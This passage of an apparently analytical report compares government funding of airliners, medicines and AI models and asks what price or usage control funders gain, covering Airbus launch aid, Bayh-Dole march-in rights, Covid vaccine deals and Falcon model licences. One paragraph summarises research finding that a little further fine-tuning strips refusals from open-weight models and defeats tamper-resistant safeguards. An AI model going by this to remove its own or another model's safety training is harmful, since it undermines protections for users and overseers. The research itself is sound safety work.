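The agreement also limited how governments could influence who bought the aircraft. They could not put unreasonable pressure on airlines to choose a particular manufacturer, or link a purchase to landing rights, development aid or defence policy. The agreement did not count government decisions on safety and environmental grounds as unreasonable pressure, so a state could still ground an aircraft it considered dangerous.

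Governments were also subject to a rule on price, which came from trade law and not from the loans. Under the 1979 Agreement on Trade in Civil Aircraft, which appears with the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, aircraft prices should be based on a reasonable expectation of recovering all costs. This rule would not have helped a government that wanted cheaper aircraft for its own airlines, since if anything it pushes prices up.

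### When too few aircraft sell

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that governments lend $2.5 billion for a new airliner and expect the manufacturer to sell 500. Ignoring interest, they need a levy of $5 million per aircraft to recover the loan. If the manufacturer sold only 251, the number of A380s Airbus delivered before it ended production in 2021, the levy would raise $1.255 billion and leave the governments $1.245 billion short.

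Interest widens the gap. If the rate is 5% and the governments wait ten years on average for their money, they need to recover about $4.07 billion, or $8.14 million per aircraft. After 251 deliveries they would have recovered about $2.04 billion, less than they lent.

The levy on each aircraft also depends on when payments are due. Under the 1992 agreement, a manufacturer pays 20% of the total by the time it has delivered 40% of the forecast number of aircraft, and 70% by the time it has delivered 85%. If the levy is equal within each stage, the manufacturer in the example pays $2.5 million on each of the first 200 aircraft, about $5.6 million on each of the next 225 and $10 million on each of the last 75. The table compares the three versions.

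| Levy | Due after 500 aircraft | Received after 251 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, without interest | $2,500 million | $1,255 million | $1,245 million |
| Rising, without interest | $2,500 million | $783 million | $1,717 million |
| Equal, with interest | $4,072 million | $2,044 million | $2,028 million |

A rising levy helps the manufacturer in the early years, when each aircraft costs most to build. But the state is due to get 30% of its money from the last 15% of the aircraft, which are the least likely to be built.

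Forecasts can also be too low. The original business case for the A300 was for only 300 aircraft, but the manufacturer built 822 A300s and A310s combined, according to Airbus (2009). If a contract continues the levy after the loan is repaid, a success like this could earn the state a good profit, but it would give the state no more say over who flew the aircraft.

### How Airbus got easier terms on the A380

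The governments had less bargaining power over the A380 than their money would suggest, even before they paid. In 2000 the British government provided £530 million (about $850 million), and France, Germany and Spain were expected to add $3 billion, according to Aviation Strategy's *Airbus prepares to bet the company* (2000). Together, this was about 31% of the $12.5 billion launch cost, just under the cap. BAE Systems, the British partner, pressed ministers by threatening to build the wings in Italy or Canada, whose governments it claimed were offering attractive deals. Ministers also wanted the 22,000 jobs that the project was expected to create.

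The A380 sold slowly. In January 2018 Airbus executives warned that the programme could end without a new $16 billion order from the airline Emirates, which went ahead with the order a few days later. The next month, Airbus said the lending governments had agreed to ease its repayments. The revised deal would help it save more than $1.4 billion, according to the trade journal AJOT.

That figure is not simply debt the governments wrote off. Airbus's estimated future obligations for all such advances fell by about 17%, mostly because of the new deal and a revised outlook for the A380. One unnamed source said the governments had not reduced the capital owed, and Airbus kept the terms confidential. But the change clearly favoured the company, which could now afford to build as few as six A380s a year. It prolonged the programme only briefly, since Airbus announced the following year that it would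 stop making the aircraft.

The governments had already paid out the loans, and most of what they could still hope to recover depended on future deliveries. If they had insisted on the original terms and Airbus had stopped production sooner, they would have received less. They were much like the bank in Dewatripont and Maskin's model, which keeps a poor project going because its first loan is already lost. The French and German governments were also Airbus's largest shareholders, so they stood to gain as owners from the concession they made as lenders.

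They don't seem to have asked for anything on prices or customers in return. In the same month, Airbus's chief executive wrote to the British government committing the company to stay in the UK "long into the future". It is unclear whether the letter was part of the bargain, but if it was, the British government again used its leverage to protect jobs.

Germany had made similar concessions before. GAO reports that the German partner, Deutsche Aerospace, suspended its repayments with the government's approval shortly before the 1992 agreement. Repayments would apparently restart only when the company itself decided it was profitable. In 1988, when the government wanted to sell the state-owned German partner to Daimler-Benz, it promised to cover export losses caused by exchange-rate changes. Launch aid was still more than a grant, since Airbus's lenders had received an estimated $3.5 billion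 in repayments by August 1993, up from less than $500 million three years earlier.

### What the trade disputes changed

The EU and the United States soon disagreed over how to measure support under the 1992 agreement. It limited manufacturers' indirect benefits, mainly from government research contracts, to 3% of the industry's annual sales. The EU added up American research budgets and estimated that the US industry had received benefits worth between 4.4% and 5.8% of sales in 1992. The United States asked Boeing and McDonnell Douglas, its two large manufacturers, to work out how much the research had saved them. Both reported no identifiable benefits, and the US government reported this to the EU.

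The agreement had no formal procedure for settling such a dispute, only consultations. FlightGlobal likewise blames the agreement's failure on the vague definition of indirect support and the lack of enforcement. A numerical limit on AI developers would also achieve little if the two sides hadn't agreed how to measure it, and even less if the developer did the measuring.

In October 2004 the United States withdrew from the agreement and took its complaint to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The EU filed a counterclaim about support for Boeing. After fifteen years of litigation, the WTO allowed the United States to put tariffs on up to $7.5 billion of European goods a year because of aid for the A380 and a later airliner, the A350. A year later it allowed the EU to retaliate against nearly $4 billion of American goods. Airbus agreed in 2020 to pay France and Spain more interest on their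 A350 loans. In 2021 the United States and the EU suspended the tariffs for five years and said they intended to finance airliners on market terms.

The litigation made state money more expensive for Airbus but gave the lenders no new rights over the aircraft. It may have reduced their leverage, because a state loan on market terms gives a developer little that a bank loan wouldn't. The net benefit *N* in the leverage formula is then close to zero, and the developer has little reason to accept conditions on price or use. A state that wants control in return for its money has to offer better terms than the market, and trade partners object to such terms.

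### Concorde and the A400M

The British and French governments had far more control over Concorde, the supersonic airliner they agreed in London on 29 November 1962 to build together. *La coopération aéronautique franco-britannique* (Touscoz, 1965) describes the agreement as one between the two governments themselves. The governments paid for development and bore nearly all of the loss. Only 14 aircraft went into service, and GAO calls the programme a technical success but "ultimately a financial disaster".

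British Airways and Air France, both state-owned at the time, were the only airlines that bought Concorde. The governments therefore had influence on both sides of the sale and could have set almost any price. But a higher price would mostly have moved public money from a state airline to a manufacturer the state was already supporting. The British government later took a share of British Airways' surplus from Concorde, until the airline bought out that share in 1984, but this recovered only a small part of the development costs.

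The British and French governments owned the airlines that bought Concorde, but they still couldn't control where it flew. In 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flights over land, which ruled out many of the routes that might have made the aircraft profitable. The United States had spent nothing on Concorde, but it could impose the ban because it controlled its own airspace.

European governments were customers for the A400M, a military transport aircraft. In 2003 seven states ordered 180 of them from Airbus at an agreed price. As buyers, they could specify what they wanted and decide how to use the aircraft, which governments that lent money for airliners could not. But when delays and rising costs endangered the programme, they could not hold Airbus to the price. In 2010 they agreed to pay €2 billion more, give up penalties for late delivery and provide another €1.5 billion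 in return for a levy on future exports.

The export levy works much like launch aid. It gives the states some income from each sale abroad but no right to choose the customer. They can block the sale of a military aircraft to a country they distrust, but that power comes from export-licensing law rather than the levy. There have been few foreign orders, so the states have probably recovered only a small part of the €1.5 billion.

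### Did public money make airliners cheaper?

A government that funds a competitor can affect prices without setting them. As Airbus began to win American customers in the late 1970s, the US government considered an import duty to offset the European subsidies. According to the economist Laura Tyson, whose account GAO cites, American airlines successfully argued against the duty because they stood to gain from Airbus's aggressive selling. European taxpayers were in effect helping American airlines buy cheaper aircraft, though no European government had chosen to help them.

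In 1988 Richard Baldwin and Paul Krugman simulated competition between the Airbus A300 and the Boeing 767, assuming that manufacturers' costs fall as they gain experience. They compared the market with and without Airbus. With Airbus present, airlines gained from lower prices and Boeing lost profits, but for Europe as a whole the gains roughly equalled the cost of the subsidy. The result depends heavily on the model, since nobody can observe what Boeing would have charged without a rival.

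Damien Neven and Paul Seabright extended this approach in 1995 to competition across several types of aircraft. They found that Airbus had taken a good deal of profit from its American rivals but had done less to lower prices. This was better for the governments as investors than for passengers, and it suggests that a state can get a reasonable return without making the product much more affordable.

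In 2004 Douglas Irwin and Nina Pavcnik used data on sales of wide-body aircraft to estimate how airlines choose between models. They found that prices rose by about 3% after the 1992 agreement, which is consistent with the subsidy cuts raising manufacturers' costs by about 5%. They also predicted that the A380 could reduce the Boeing 747's share of the long-range wide-body market by up to 14.8 percentage points, but would take even more sales from Airbus's own large aircraft.

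A 3% price change is small compared with the discounts a government might want for its hospitals or universities, and it affected every airline that bought a new wide-body aircraft. A state that funds a competitor can probably make a technology somewhat cheaper for everyone. If it wants a lower price for particular buyers, it has to write that into the contract, and the Airbus governments did not do this in their treaties. The three studies measure prices, profits and economic welfare, not government control over how airlines used the aircraft, so they provide no evidence that launch aid gave a state such control.

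## Could governments control the price of medicines they helped pay for?

Medicines are a closer precedent for AI than airliners are. Each aircraft costs Airbus a great deal to build, but once somebody has discovered a drug and shown that it works, a company can usually make more tablets for very little. The price therefore depends mostly on who has the legal right to make the drug. A patent lets its owner stop others from making it, generally until 20 years after the application, and the owner can license a manufacturer to make it. AI models also cost a lot to develop and little to copy, although developers rely more on secrecy than on patents.

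The United States has the longest record of trying to use research funding to lower medicine prices. Its National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, yet Americans paid at least 3.22 times as much for brand-name drugs in 2022 as people in comparable countries. That estimate comes from a study for the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, cited in GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2026).

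### Who owns a publicly funded invention

Before 1980 the federal government owned the patents on university discoveries it had paid for. Agencies licensed fewer than 5% of their patents to companies, according to *Despite Trump Cabinet member's claim, taxpayer-funded science pays dividends* (Liotta, 2026), an opinion article by a chemist who helped develop early HIV drugs. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 let the recipients of federal research money keep the patents and license them. In Grossman and Hart's terms, the recipient gets the residual control rights and the government keeps a few specific ones.

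One of these is a worldwide, non-exclusive licence to use the invention, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. The government can also have a contractor use the invention on its behalf. In principle, it could therefore commission its own supply of a drug for veterans' hospitals without asking the patent owner. But the licence covers only inventions the government funded, and it does not help people who buy the drug at a pharmacy.

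The recipient must also disclose an invention to the agency within two months of hearing about it from the inventor, decide within two years whether to keep the rights, and file a patent application within another year. The National Law Review's *Government-Funded Inventions and iEdison* warns that ownership depends on meeting these duties.

It also explains how companies can avoid them. The act applies only to inventions conceived, or first made to work, under a federal funding agreement, so a company with other money can develop its most important inventions first and take federal funding afterwards for something else. A well-funded AI developer could do the same, leaving the state with rights over only the less valuable part of its work.

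### March-in rights and the petitions to use them

The government's strongest right is march-in. The agency that funded an invention can make the patent owner or exclusive licensee grant a licence to another company on reasonable terms, and can grant one itself if they refuse. It needs one of four grounds:

- The owner is not taking effective steps to achieve "practical application" of the invention.
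- The owner or licensee is not reasonably meeting a health or safety need.
- They are not meeting requirements for public use in federal regulations.
- An exclusive licensee has broken a promise to manufacture in the United States, or never made one when the law required it.

None of these mentions price. Campaigners who want march-in used against expensive drugs rely on the act's definition of practical application, which requires the invention's benefits to be available to the public "on reasonable terms". They argue that terms include the price. UNeMed's *Section by Section Analysis of the Bayh Dole Act* (2026), from a university licensing office in Nebraska, says critics of the act came up with this reading twenty years after Congress passed the law. No court has settled the question, because no agency has ever marched in.

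Agencies have received about a dozen petitions since 1980, mostly about the price of drugs and other medical products, and have refused them all. In 2004 NIH rejected one over Norvir, an HIV drug whose American price had risen about fivefold, and said that drug pricing was a matter for Congress. In 2010 it rejected another over a shortage of Fabrazyme, which treats a rare inherited disease, because no other company could have won approval for its own version in time to help.

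The best-known petitions concerned Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug that came out of federally funded research at the University of California. It could cost an uninsured patient as much as $178,000 a year. One person GAO interviewed put the price in other rich countries at $30,000 to $57,000. In March 2023 HHS refused to march in because the drug was widely available. It also doubted that march-in would lower the price, given how long the proceedings would take and how little time the patents had left. The last of the three patents in the petitions expires in August 2027.

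Part of the delay comes from the law. When an agency relies on the practical application ground, on which the price argument mainly depends, its decision has no effect until the owner has exhausted its appeals. In the leverage formula, *t* is the chance that the state will carry out its threat, and after about a dozen refusals to march in, a drug company has good reason to think that chance is close to zero. The threat of march-in may still have some value against owners who do nothing with their inventions. Several people told GAO that it gives agencies leverage to get inventions onto the market.

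Even a determined agency could open few drugs to competition by marching in, because most have some patents that the government did not fund. Marching in on one patent achieves little if another still keeps competitors out. Lisa Ouellette and Bhaven Sampat, whose 2024 study GAO cites, looked at 883 new drugs approved between 1985 and 2022. They found that 68 had at least one patent that disclosed federal funding, but only 18 had disclosures in all their patents. HHS researchers looked only at unexpired patents and found that 50 of the 63 drug products with some federally funded patents also had patents without federal funding.

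Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, eventually negotiated a price for Xtandi of about half the list price, to take effect in January 2027. Its power to do so comes from a 2022 law and doesn't depend on who paid for the research.

### Two attempts to settle the question of price

Two administrations have tried to settle whether price can justify march-in. In January 2021, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that writes the Bayh-Dole regulations, proposed ruling out march-in based on price alone. The proposal drew about 81,000 comments, according to a 2023 NIST presentation. President Biden then told NIST to consider dropping that provision, according to King & Spalding's *The Administration Takes Aim At Drug Prices Again*.

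In December 2023 NIST took the opposite position in draft guidance, which listed price as a factor agencies could consider. An agency could ask whether a company was selling the product on unreasonable terms or exploiting a health need to charge an "extreme and unjustified" price.

The draft was more cautious than the argument over it suggested. It was not binding and didn't define an unreasonable price. NIST illustrated it with eight invented cases. Three were about developing drugs, and none of those three included price as a reason to march in. The two cases that discussed price were about water purification and respiratory masks in an emergency.

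About 91% of the 51,762 comments that GAO analysed supported the draft. That is weak evidence of public opinion, since 98% of the comments followed one of nine templates. All 52 comments from universities opposed it. Most argued that companies and their investors would avoid federally funded inventions if an agency could later intervene over price. This is plausible, but GAO points out that it can't be tested because no agency has ever intervened in this way.

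Some officials at the agencies that helped write the draft also disagreed with including price. NIST revised the text in 2024, but by December 2025 it had neither finished the guidance nor set a date to finish it. It cited a lack of consensus and, after the change of president, new priorities. Jones Day's *Unintended Consequences* (2026) says the current administration does not seem to share its predecessor's interest in using march-in to influence prices.

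### Harvard's patents and a share of the royalties

The Trump administration has taken an interest in Bayh-Dole for other reasons. On 8 August 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Harvard University accusing it of disclosing inventions late, failing to favour American industry and doing too little to bring inventions into use. He said his department was starting the process of licensing Harvard's patents to others, according to MBHB's *From Technology Transfer to Takings Clause*. The department would also take ownership of inventions that Harvard had not disclosed in time. Taipei Times (2025) reported that Harvard had until 5 September to show it had complied.

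A Harvard spokesperson told MLex that this was "yet another retaliatory effort" against the university. The administration had already cancelled all of Harvard's federal grants, which a court later restored. Ouellette, a Stanford law professor, told the Wall Street Journal that she had never seen the government try to reclaim a university's patents. GAO reported in February 2026 that no agency had ever exercised march-in rights.

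The letter included no request for lower prices, but it showed that a government can use old funding conditions as leverage in an unrelated dispute. A threat to take ownership is also easier to carry out than a threat to march in over price, because the government only has to prove that the university missed a deadline. A developer that accepts public money should probably expect a later government to read the contract more strictly than the one that signed it.

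Lutnick also said in September 2025 that taxpayers should get half the profit from university patents. Soon afterwards, NIST issued a call for research proposals under which it might require recipients to share royalties or other revenue with the Commerce Department (Zhang 2025, *Commerce Moves to Take Cut of Research Patents*). The wider plan was still under discussion in February 2026, with no formal proposal, according to Dixon (2026), *New proposal would tax, stifle US innovation*.

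Lawyers who see some merit in the idea note that it concerns money, not ownership. *Is The Government's Claim To University Patent Royalties A Better Deal* (Chan and Tierney, 2026) suggests that a government that shared in the royalties might help universities enforce their patents. Stephen Ezell of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, objects that the government already gets 20 times as much in tax from university research parks as it would from half of the royalties. Neither argument is about affordability. Royalties are usually a percentage of sales, so a government that took half of them would tend to earn more from an expensive drug than from a cheap one. Its interests would be closer to the manufacturer's, as they were with launch aid.

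### The reasonable-pricing clause

NIH once tried to set terms on price at the start of its collaborations with companies. In 1989, after public anger over the cost of the HIV drug AZT, it added a clause to its cooperative research and development agreements, under which a company works with government scientists and usually gets the first option on a licence to what they invent. The clause called for a "reasonable relationship" between the price of a licensed product, the public investment in it, and the public's health and safety needs, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *NIH's Access Planning Policy for Patent Licenses*.

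The clause contained no formula and no maximum price. Taxol, a cancer drug that NIH developed with Bristol-Myers Squibb under a 1991 agreement, shows how little such wording could achieve. The company accepted similar language, but promised only to consider the three factors when it set a fair market price. GAO reported in 2003 that worldwide sales had reached about $9 billion and that NIH had received $35 million in royalties, about 0.4% of sales. NIH had offered the company its research data but had no patent on the drug itself, which left it in a weak position.

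NIH dropped the clause in April 1995. Harold Varmus, then its director, said that the clause had driven companies away from useful collaborations without benefiting the public. In the Petrie-Flom Center's article, the law professor Jorge Contreras attributes the decision to industry pressure. Both accounts could be true, because companies could put pressure on NIH by declining to collaborate.

People who argue that the clause did harm usually cite the number of new agreements. NIH signed a few dozen a year while the clause was in force, including 32 in the financial year 1995. In 1996 it signed 87. Industry groups and many universities treat this jump as proof that the clause had kept companies out.

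Critics of that reading, including the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, point out that in 1996 NIH began counting a new, simpler kind of agreement, mainly for transferring research materials. These made up about half of that year's total. Without them, the total rose from 32 to somewhere in the forties, and the number of standard agreements did not keep rising in the following years. The period before 1989 also offers very little basis for comparison. Congress had authorised such agreements only in 1986, so the early figures mostly show a new programme getting started.

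The clause probably deterred some companies, since several said so and they had little to gain from an undefined promise about price. But the figures can't show how many it deterred, whether the lost projects would have produced a drug, or what effect a clearer clause would have had. A fixed discount, for example, would have let companies calculate the cost, which they couldn't do with a duty to charge a reasonable price.

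### Oxford and AstraZeneca

The Covid-19 pandemic was a better test of setting terms early. Scientists at the University of Oxford designed a vaccine, and Samuel Cross and colleagues estimated in *BMJ Global Health* in 2021 that public and charitable funders had paid for at least 97% of the identifiable research behind it. The British government gave the project £65.5 million in May 2020 and agreed to buy 100 million doses.

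Oxford first said it would normally offer its Covid inventions royalty-free to any manufacturer. It then gave AstraZeneca an exclusive licence, after the Gates Foundation urged it to find a large partner. In return, AstraZeneca agreed to sell the vaccine without profit during the pandemic, and permanently to low- and middle-income countries. The price condition therefore came from the university, which owned the rights, not from the government that funded much of the work.

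Governments did get cheap vaccine doses. The European Union's contract, which the Italian broadcaster RAI published in February 2021, put the cost of 300 million doses at €870 million, or €2.90 each. The EU paid €336 million of this in advance, which left €1.78 a dose still to pay, the figure a Belgian minister had accidentally revealed.

South Africa paid $5.25 a dose for vaccine from the Serum Institute of India, which made it under licence from AstraZeneca. Europe paid about $3.50 a dose with the advance included, so South Africa paid about 50% more, even though the promise was meant to favour poorer countries. News reports said South Africa was paying more than twice as much as Europe because they used a European price of €1.78, which left out the advance. A South African health official said he had been told that richer countries got a discount because they had invested in the research.

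AstraZeneca also had a say in when the promise ended. Under an agreement with the Brazilian manufacturer Fiocruz, which the Financial Times reported in October 2020, the pandemic period would end in July 2021 unless AstraZeneca decided in good faith that the pandemic was continuing. The company kept to no-profit pricing past July, but it began to take a modest profit on new orders in November 2021, 18 months before the World Health Organization ended its global emergency. Poorer countries kept the no-profit price, but it became of little use in 2024, when AstraZeneca withdrew the vaccine worldwide because demand had moved to newer ones.

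A low price also didn't determine who got the vaccine first. In early 2021 AstraZeneca delivered far fewer doses to the EU than planned, and the EU sued the company. India restricted exports from the Serum Institute during its own outbreak, which left many African countries waiting for doses they could afford.

### Moderna

In April and July 2020, the American government agreed to pay Moderna, a biotechnology company that had never brought a product to market, up to $955 million towards developing a vaccine, including the large final trial. In August it ordered 100 million doses for up to $1.525 billion, or $15.25 each, with an option to buy 400 million more. Counting the development money, the first 100 million doses cost about $24.80 each.

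In July 2020 a Moderna executive told Congress that the company would not sell its vaccine at cost. AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson said at the same hearing that they would, at least during the pandemic. The government later paid Moderna about $16.50 a dose, and in July 2022 it paid about $26 a dose for an updated booster. Because the government bought the doses, it fully controlled what patients paid, and it gave them the vaccine for free.

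That control ended when the government stopped buying for the whole population. In autumn 2023 Moderna set a list price of just under $130, more than eight times what the government had first paid. Moderna argued that it now had to supply single-dose syringes to a smaller market and bear the cost of unsold vaccine. These are real costs, but the contracts did not require Moderna to show that they justified the increase. After criticism from senators, Moderna promised free doses for people without insurance.

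The government did have some rights it could have used, because Moderna's development contract carried the usual Bayh-Dole terms. Some other Covid vaccine deals lacked those terms because they used a more flexible type of contract, called an other transaction agreement. But march-in rights would have covered only inventions that Moderna made with money from its development contract, and much of its technology was older.

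NIH, Dartmouth College and the Scripps Research Institute jointly owned a more useful patent, on a way of stabilising the protein that the vaccine teaches the body to recognise. Moderna sold the vaccine for two years before taking a licence in December 2022. It paid $400 million and agreed to royalties on future sales, but announced no limit on the price. By then, threatening to withhold the licence would have meant threatening a vaccine that millions of Americans were using.

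| | Oxford–AstraZeneca | Moderna |
|---|---|---|
| Price condition | No profit during the pandemic, and permanently for poorer countries | A price for each federal order |
| When the parties agreed it | With the exclusive licence, before the main trials | With each order |
| Early price per dose | About $3.50 in the EU, $5.25 in South Africa | $15.25, excluding development money |
| Later price | Modest profit on new orders from late 2021 | List price of just under $130 from autumn 2023 |

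### Asking before the licence or afterwards

The two vaccines suggest that a funder gets better terms on price if it asks before handing over the rights. Oxford negotiated while it had something AstraZeneca could not get elsewhere. The American government asked Moderna for a licence fee after the company already had a factory network, regulatory approval and customers. The march-in petitions came even later, when the funder could act only through a slow legal process, and doing so might deter other companies.

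Two vaccines are too few to prove this, and they differed in other ways. AstraZeneca was a large company with many other products and could afford to forgo a profit on one of them, while Moderna had nothing else to sell. AstraZeneca might have accepted a no-profit price even if the university had been less insistent. Setting terms early is also not always enough. NIH's reasonable-pricing clause came before the licence too, and NIH got very little from it. Early terms seem to work when they are specific and the funder owns something the company needs. Oxford's terms would have been stronger if an outside body had decided when the pandemic was over and if the same price had bound every manufacturer.

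NIH is now trying again to set terms early. Since October 2025, a company that wants to license an NIH-owned patent for a drug, vaccine or medical device has had to submit a plan for patients' access to the product, and NIH (2025) will not grant the licence until it approves the plan. A company might promise to charge Americans no more than people in other developed countries, or not to raise prices faster than inflation. If the company breaks its commitments, NIH can narrow the licence, make it non-exclusive, end it or charge a further royalty.

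These sanctions are more practical than march-in, and a company can see them before it invests. But the plan only has to go as far as is "commercially reasonable", and NIH can agree to change it later. The head of the Bayh-Dole Coalition, which campaigns to protect the act, argues in *Government Taking a Cut of University Royalties Would Threaten Bayh-Dole’s ROI* (IPWatchdog, 2025) that the policy undermines licensing of NIH's inventions.

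The policy also covers only a small part of what NIH pays for. In 2024 NIH spent more than $5 billion on its own laboratories and signed 38 commercial patent licences, but it gave more than $37 billion to universities and other outside institutions, whose patents are exempt. The policy applies only to patents the government owns outright, so it would not have covered the one Moderna needed. Companies don't have to provide a public version of their plans until three months after a product wins approval, so it will probably be years before anyone can compare the promises with the prices.

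## How do software and licensing change what a state can control?

The governments that backed Airbus could count every aircraft it delivered. An AI developer can copy its model in minutes, change it overnight, or sell access to it for years without handing it over. Some of these differences leave a funding state with less control than it would have over an aircraft, and others could give it more, but much depends on who holds the model's weights.

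### An airliner and an AI model compared

The table shows whether a state that funds a model has more or fewer opportunities for control than one that funds an airliner. The state can use these opportunities only if its contract or the law allows it, or if it runs the servers itself.

| Feature | Hosted model | Weights in customers' hands |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one more unit | More | Fewer |
| Factories and workshare | Fewer | Fewer |
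| Certification of a fixed design | Fewer | Fewer |
| Spare parts | More | Fewer |
| Resale | More | Fewer |
| Updates | More | Fewer |
| Speed of obsolescence | Fewer, unless the developer needs new funding | Fewer, unless the developer needs new funding |
| Mobility of staff | Fewer | Fewer |

Discounting a hosted model for hospitals costs the developer much less than discounting an airliner costs its manufacturer, because each extra user requires only some compute. Once customers have the weights, they can make more copies themselves, and nobody can count those copies.

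The Airbus governments gained jobs from the factories, but BAE could also use the factories to threaten ministers. A data centre employs few people once it is running, and the developer can take the weights elsewhere after training. A state that hosts one therefore has less leverage over the developer, although it also has fewer jobs to lose if it carries out a threat.

Aviation regulators approve a fixed design, and the manufacturer needs their consent to change it. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, regulators around the world grounded the type in March 2019, and the American regulator kept its ban in place until November 2020. AI models change too often for design approval to work the same way. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the decades-long product timelines of 1960s aerospace with quarterly releases in AI. A certificate for one version would soon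 apply to a model that few people use, and anyone who holds the weights can alter that version.

An airliner needs spare parts for decades, which gives the supplier's government some power over the owner. Western sanctions cut Russian airlines off from Airbus and Boeing parts in 2022, but the airlines kept flying, partly by stripping other aircraft and importing parts through third countries. The user of a hosted model depends more on the supplier, because every request needs the provider's servers. Someone who has downloaded the weights needs only suitable hardware and electricity to run the model.

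An airline that sells an aircraft no longer has it, and the buyer has to register it, whereas someone who sells a copy of a model's weights still has the original. A provider can correct a fault in a hosted model for every user at once, but people running their own copies can ignore the correction.

Models go out of date quickly, so a ten-year promise about a single model may be worth little after the second year unless the developer needs state money again for the next one.

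Staff can leave quickly too, and a state's contract with a laboratory doesn't bind those who do. An engineer who leaves Airbus can't build a rival airliner without factories and a decade of funding, but former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded the French developer Mistral AI. A foreign company can also buy the whole team, as the American chipmaker AMD did with Silo AI, a Finnish company that had used publicly funded supercomputers.

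### Hosted access, private licences and open weights

Whoever runs the servers can price, restrict or withdraw hosted access, and so can any government that can give that company orders. According to Leicht (2026) in *The Moonshot*, the US government used export controls in June 2026 to force the shutdown of Fable 5, then the leading frontier model. The government was concerned about domestic cybersecurity, but users in allied countries also lost access. Its power came from law and didn't depend on public funding. A foreign state that had paid for access could have done little, because a contract doesn't override the export law of the supplier's country.

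A customer with secrets to protect may prefer to run the model on its own machines. Airbus now has such secrets to protect as a customer of Mistral AI. Their agreement, announced in May, covers highly confidential and military work under strict security and sovereignty requirements (Airbus, 2026). If a developer gives such a customer the model's weights, the contract can limit where the customer runs them and who can use them, but the developer relies on the customer to keep them secure.

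Mistral lost control of an unreleased model in January 2024, when an unknown user posted it online. Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. The copy carried a watermark, which could help the company trace the source but not undo the leak. If a state requires a developer to license its model to twenty ministries and hospitals, the model could also leak from any of them.

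Once a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot recall them. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train it further. Researchers have repeatedly found that a small amount of further training removes most refusals, for a tiny fraction of the original training cost. Some teams have built safeguards meant to resist this, but Qi and colleagues tested several in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) and found that small changes in the attack could defeat them.

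Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems to work better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text on certain biological risks, and the resulting models withstood much more retraining than earlier defences had. The models could still use such information if someone supplied it in a request. A state that funds an open-weight model should therefore probably attach its safety conditions to the training data and the decision to release, because it can enforce very little afterwards. This applies to public programmes such as the EU's EUROPA project, whose model will be openly available, according to *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation* (The Brussels Times).

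Owners of large data centres keep some control over a model even when its weights are open. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, point out that running a model takes compute, further training and oversight that only a few organisations can provide. A state could refuse to run a particular large model on its own machines, but this gives it no control over small models, which people can run on an ordinary computer.

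### What happened to Falcon's royalty

It is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights, since a computer produces them automatically. A developer that releases open weights may therefore have to rely on contract law to enforce its licence. The United Arab Emirates' Falcon models are a good test of such licences because their developer, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), is a state body, part of Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council. TII owned the models, so it didn't need to negotiate terms with a private company.

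The first Falcon licence, which TII (2023) issued in May of that year, required commercial users to ask permission first. By default, they then owed 10% of the revenue attributable to Falcon above $1 million a year. A company that earned $5 million from it in a year would have paid $400,000. The licence also covered models that others trained on Falcon's outputs. A similar term would cover the smaller model in the earlier example, which a developer trains to escape a price cap. But users calculated the revenue themselves, and the licence gave TII no right to inspect their accounts.

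On 31 May TII dropped the royalty on Falcon 40B, its largest model at the time, and moved it to Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets people use, alter and sell software for any purpose without payment. TII's *UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty Free* (2023) attributes the change to "global demand for inclusive access to AI" and mentions that Falcon ranked first on a public leaderboard of language models. TII had full control over the model's price and gave it up within weeks, evidently because it wanted users and prestige more than royalties.

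TII regained some control in September with its licence for the much larger Falcon 180B (TII, 2023). The model was free for most purposes, including commercial products, but companies needed a separate licence to sell shared access to it. TII explains in its FAQ that they could still rent servers to run a private copy. This restriction was probably easier to enforce than the original royalty, because there are fewer hosting companies than users and they have to advertise their services.

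The Falcon 180B licence also required users to follow a policy that TII could update. In May 2024 TII (2024) dropped the hosting restriction for a smaller model, Falcon 2, but kept the policy. TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024) for Falcon 3 prohibits unlawful use, harming minors or other living beings, spreading falsehoods to harm people, and harassment. TII can change these rules at any time, but it can't see whether people follow them on their own computers.

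TII has not returned to Apache 2.0 for all its models. ITWeb's *TII Launches Falcon Reasoning* (2026) reports that Falcon H1R, a small model released in January 2026, came with TII's own licence. Gulf News' *New Abu Dhabi AI models speak Emirati, transcribe six languages* reports that TII also plans to offer Falcon-Emirati, a model for the local dialect, through a chat platform. TII can change the rules for every user on that platform.

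### A levy on tokens

Providers of hosted models usually charge by the token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes. A state could therefore try to recover an advance through a levy on tokens, much as governments did with aircraft. Suppose, as an invented example, that it lends a developer $2.5 billion and charges a 5% levy on sales at $10 per million tokens. The levy brings in $0.50 per million tokens. To recover an advance *K* with a levy rate *r* and a price *p* per million tokens, the developer has to sell *n* million tokens:

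*n = K / (r × p) = $2.5 billion / (0.05 × $10) = 5 billion*

The developer needs $50 billion in sales, which means selling 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> tokens at $10 per million, or 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> if the price falls tenfold. Sales of $50 billion equal about 25 months of OpenAI's revenue at the rate it reported in March 2026. Few developers that need state money will sell that much.

Falling prices matter because a model has only a short time to earn revenue. If the developer sells 10<sup>15</sup> tokens in the first year, the levy raises $500 million. If the price falls tenfold each year while usage triples, the levy raises $150 million in the second year and $45 million in the third, and the total would never exceed about $714 million. Usage would have to grow more than eightfold every year to repay the advance.

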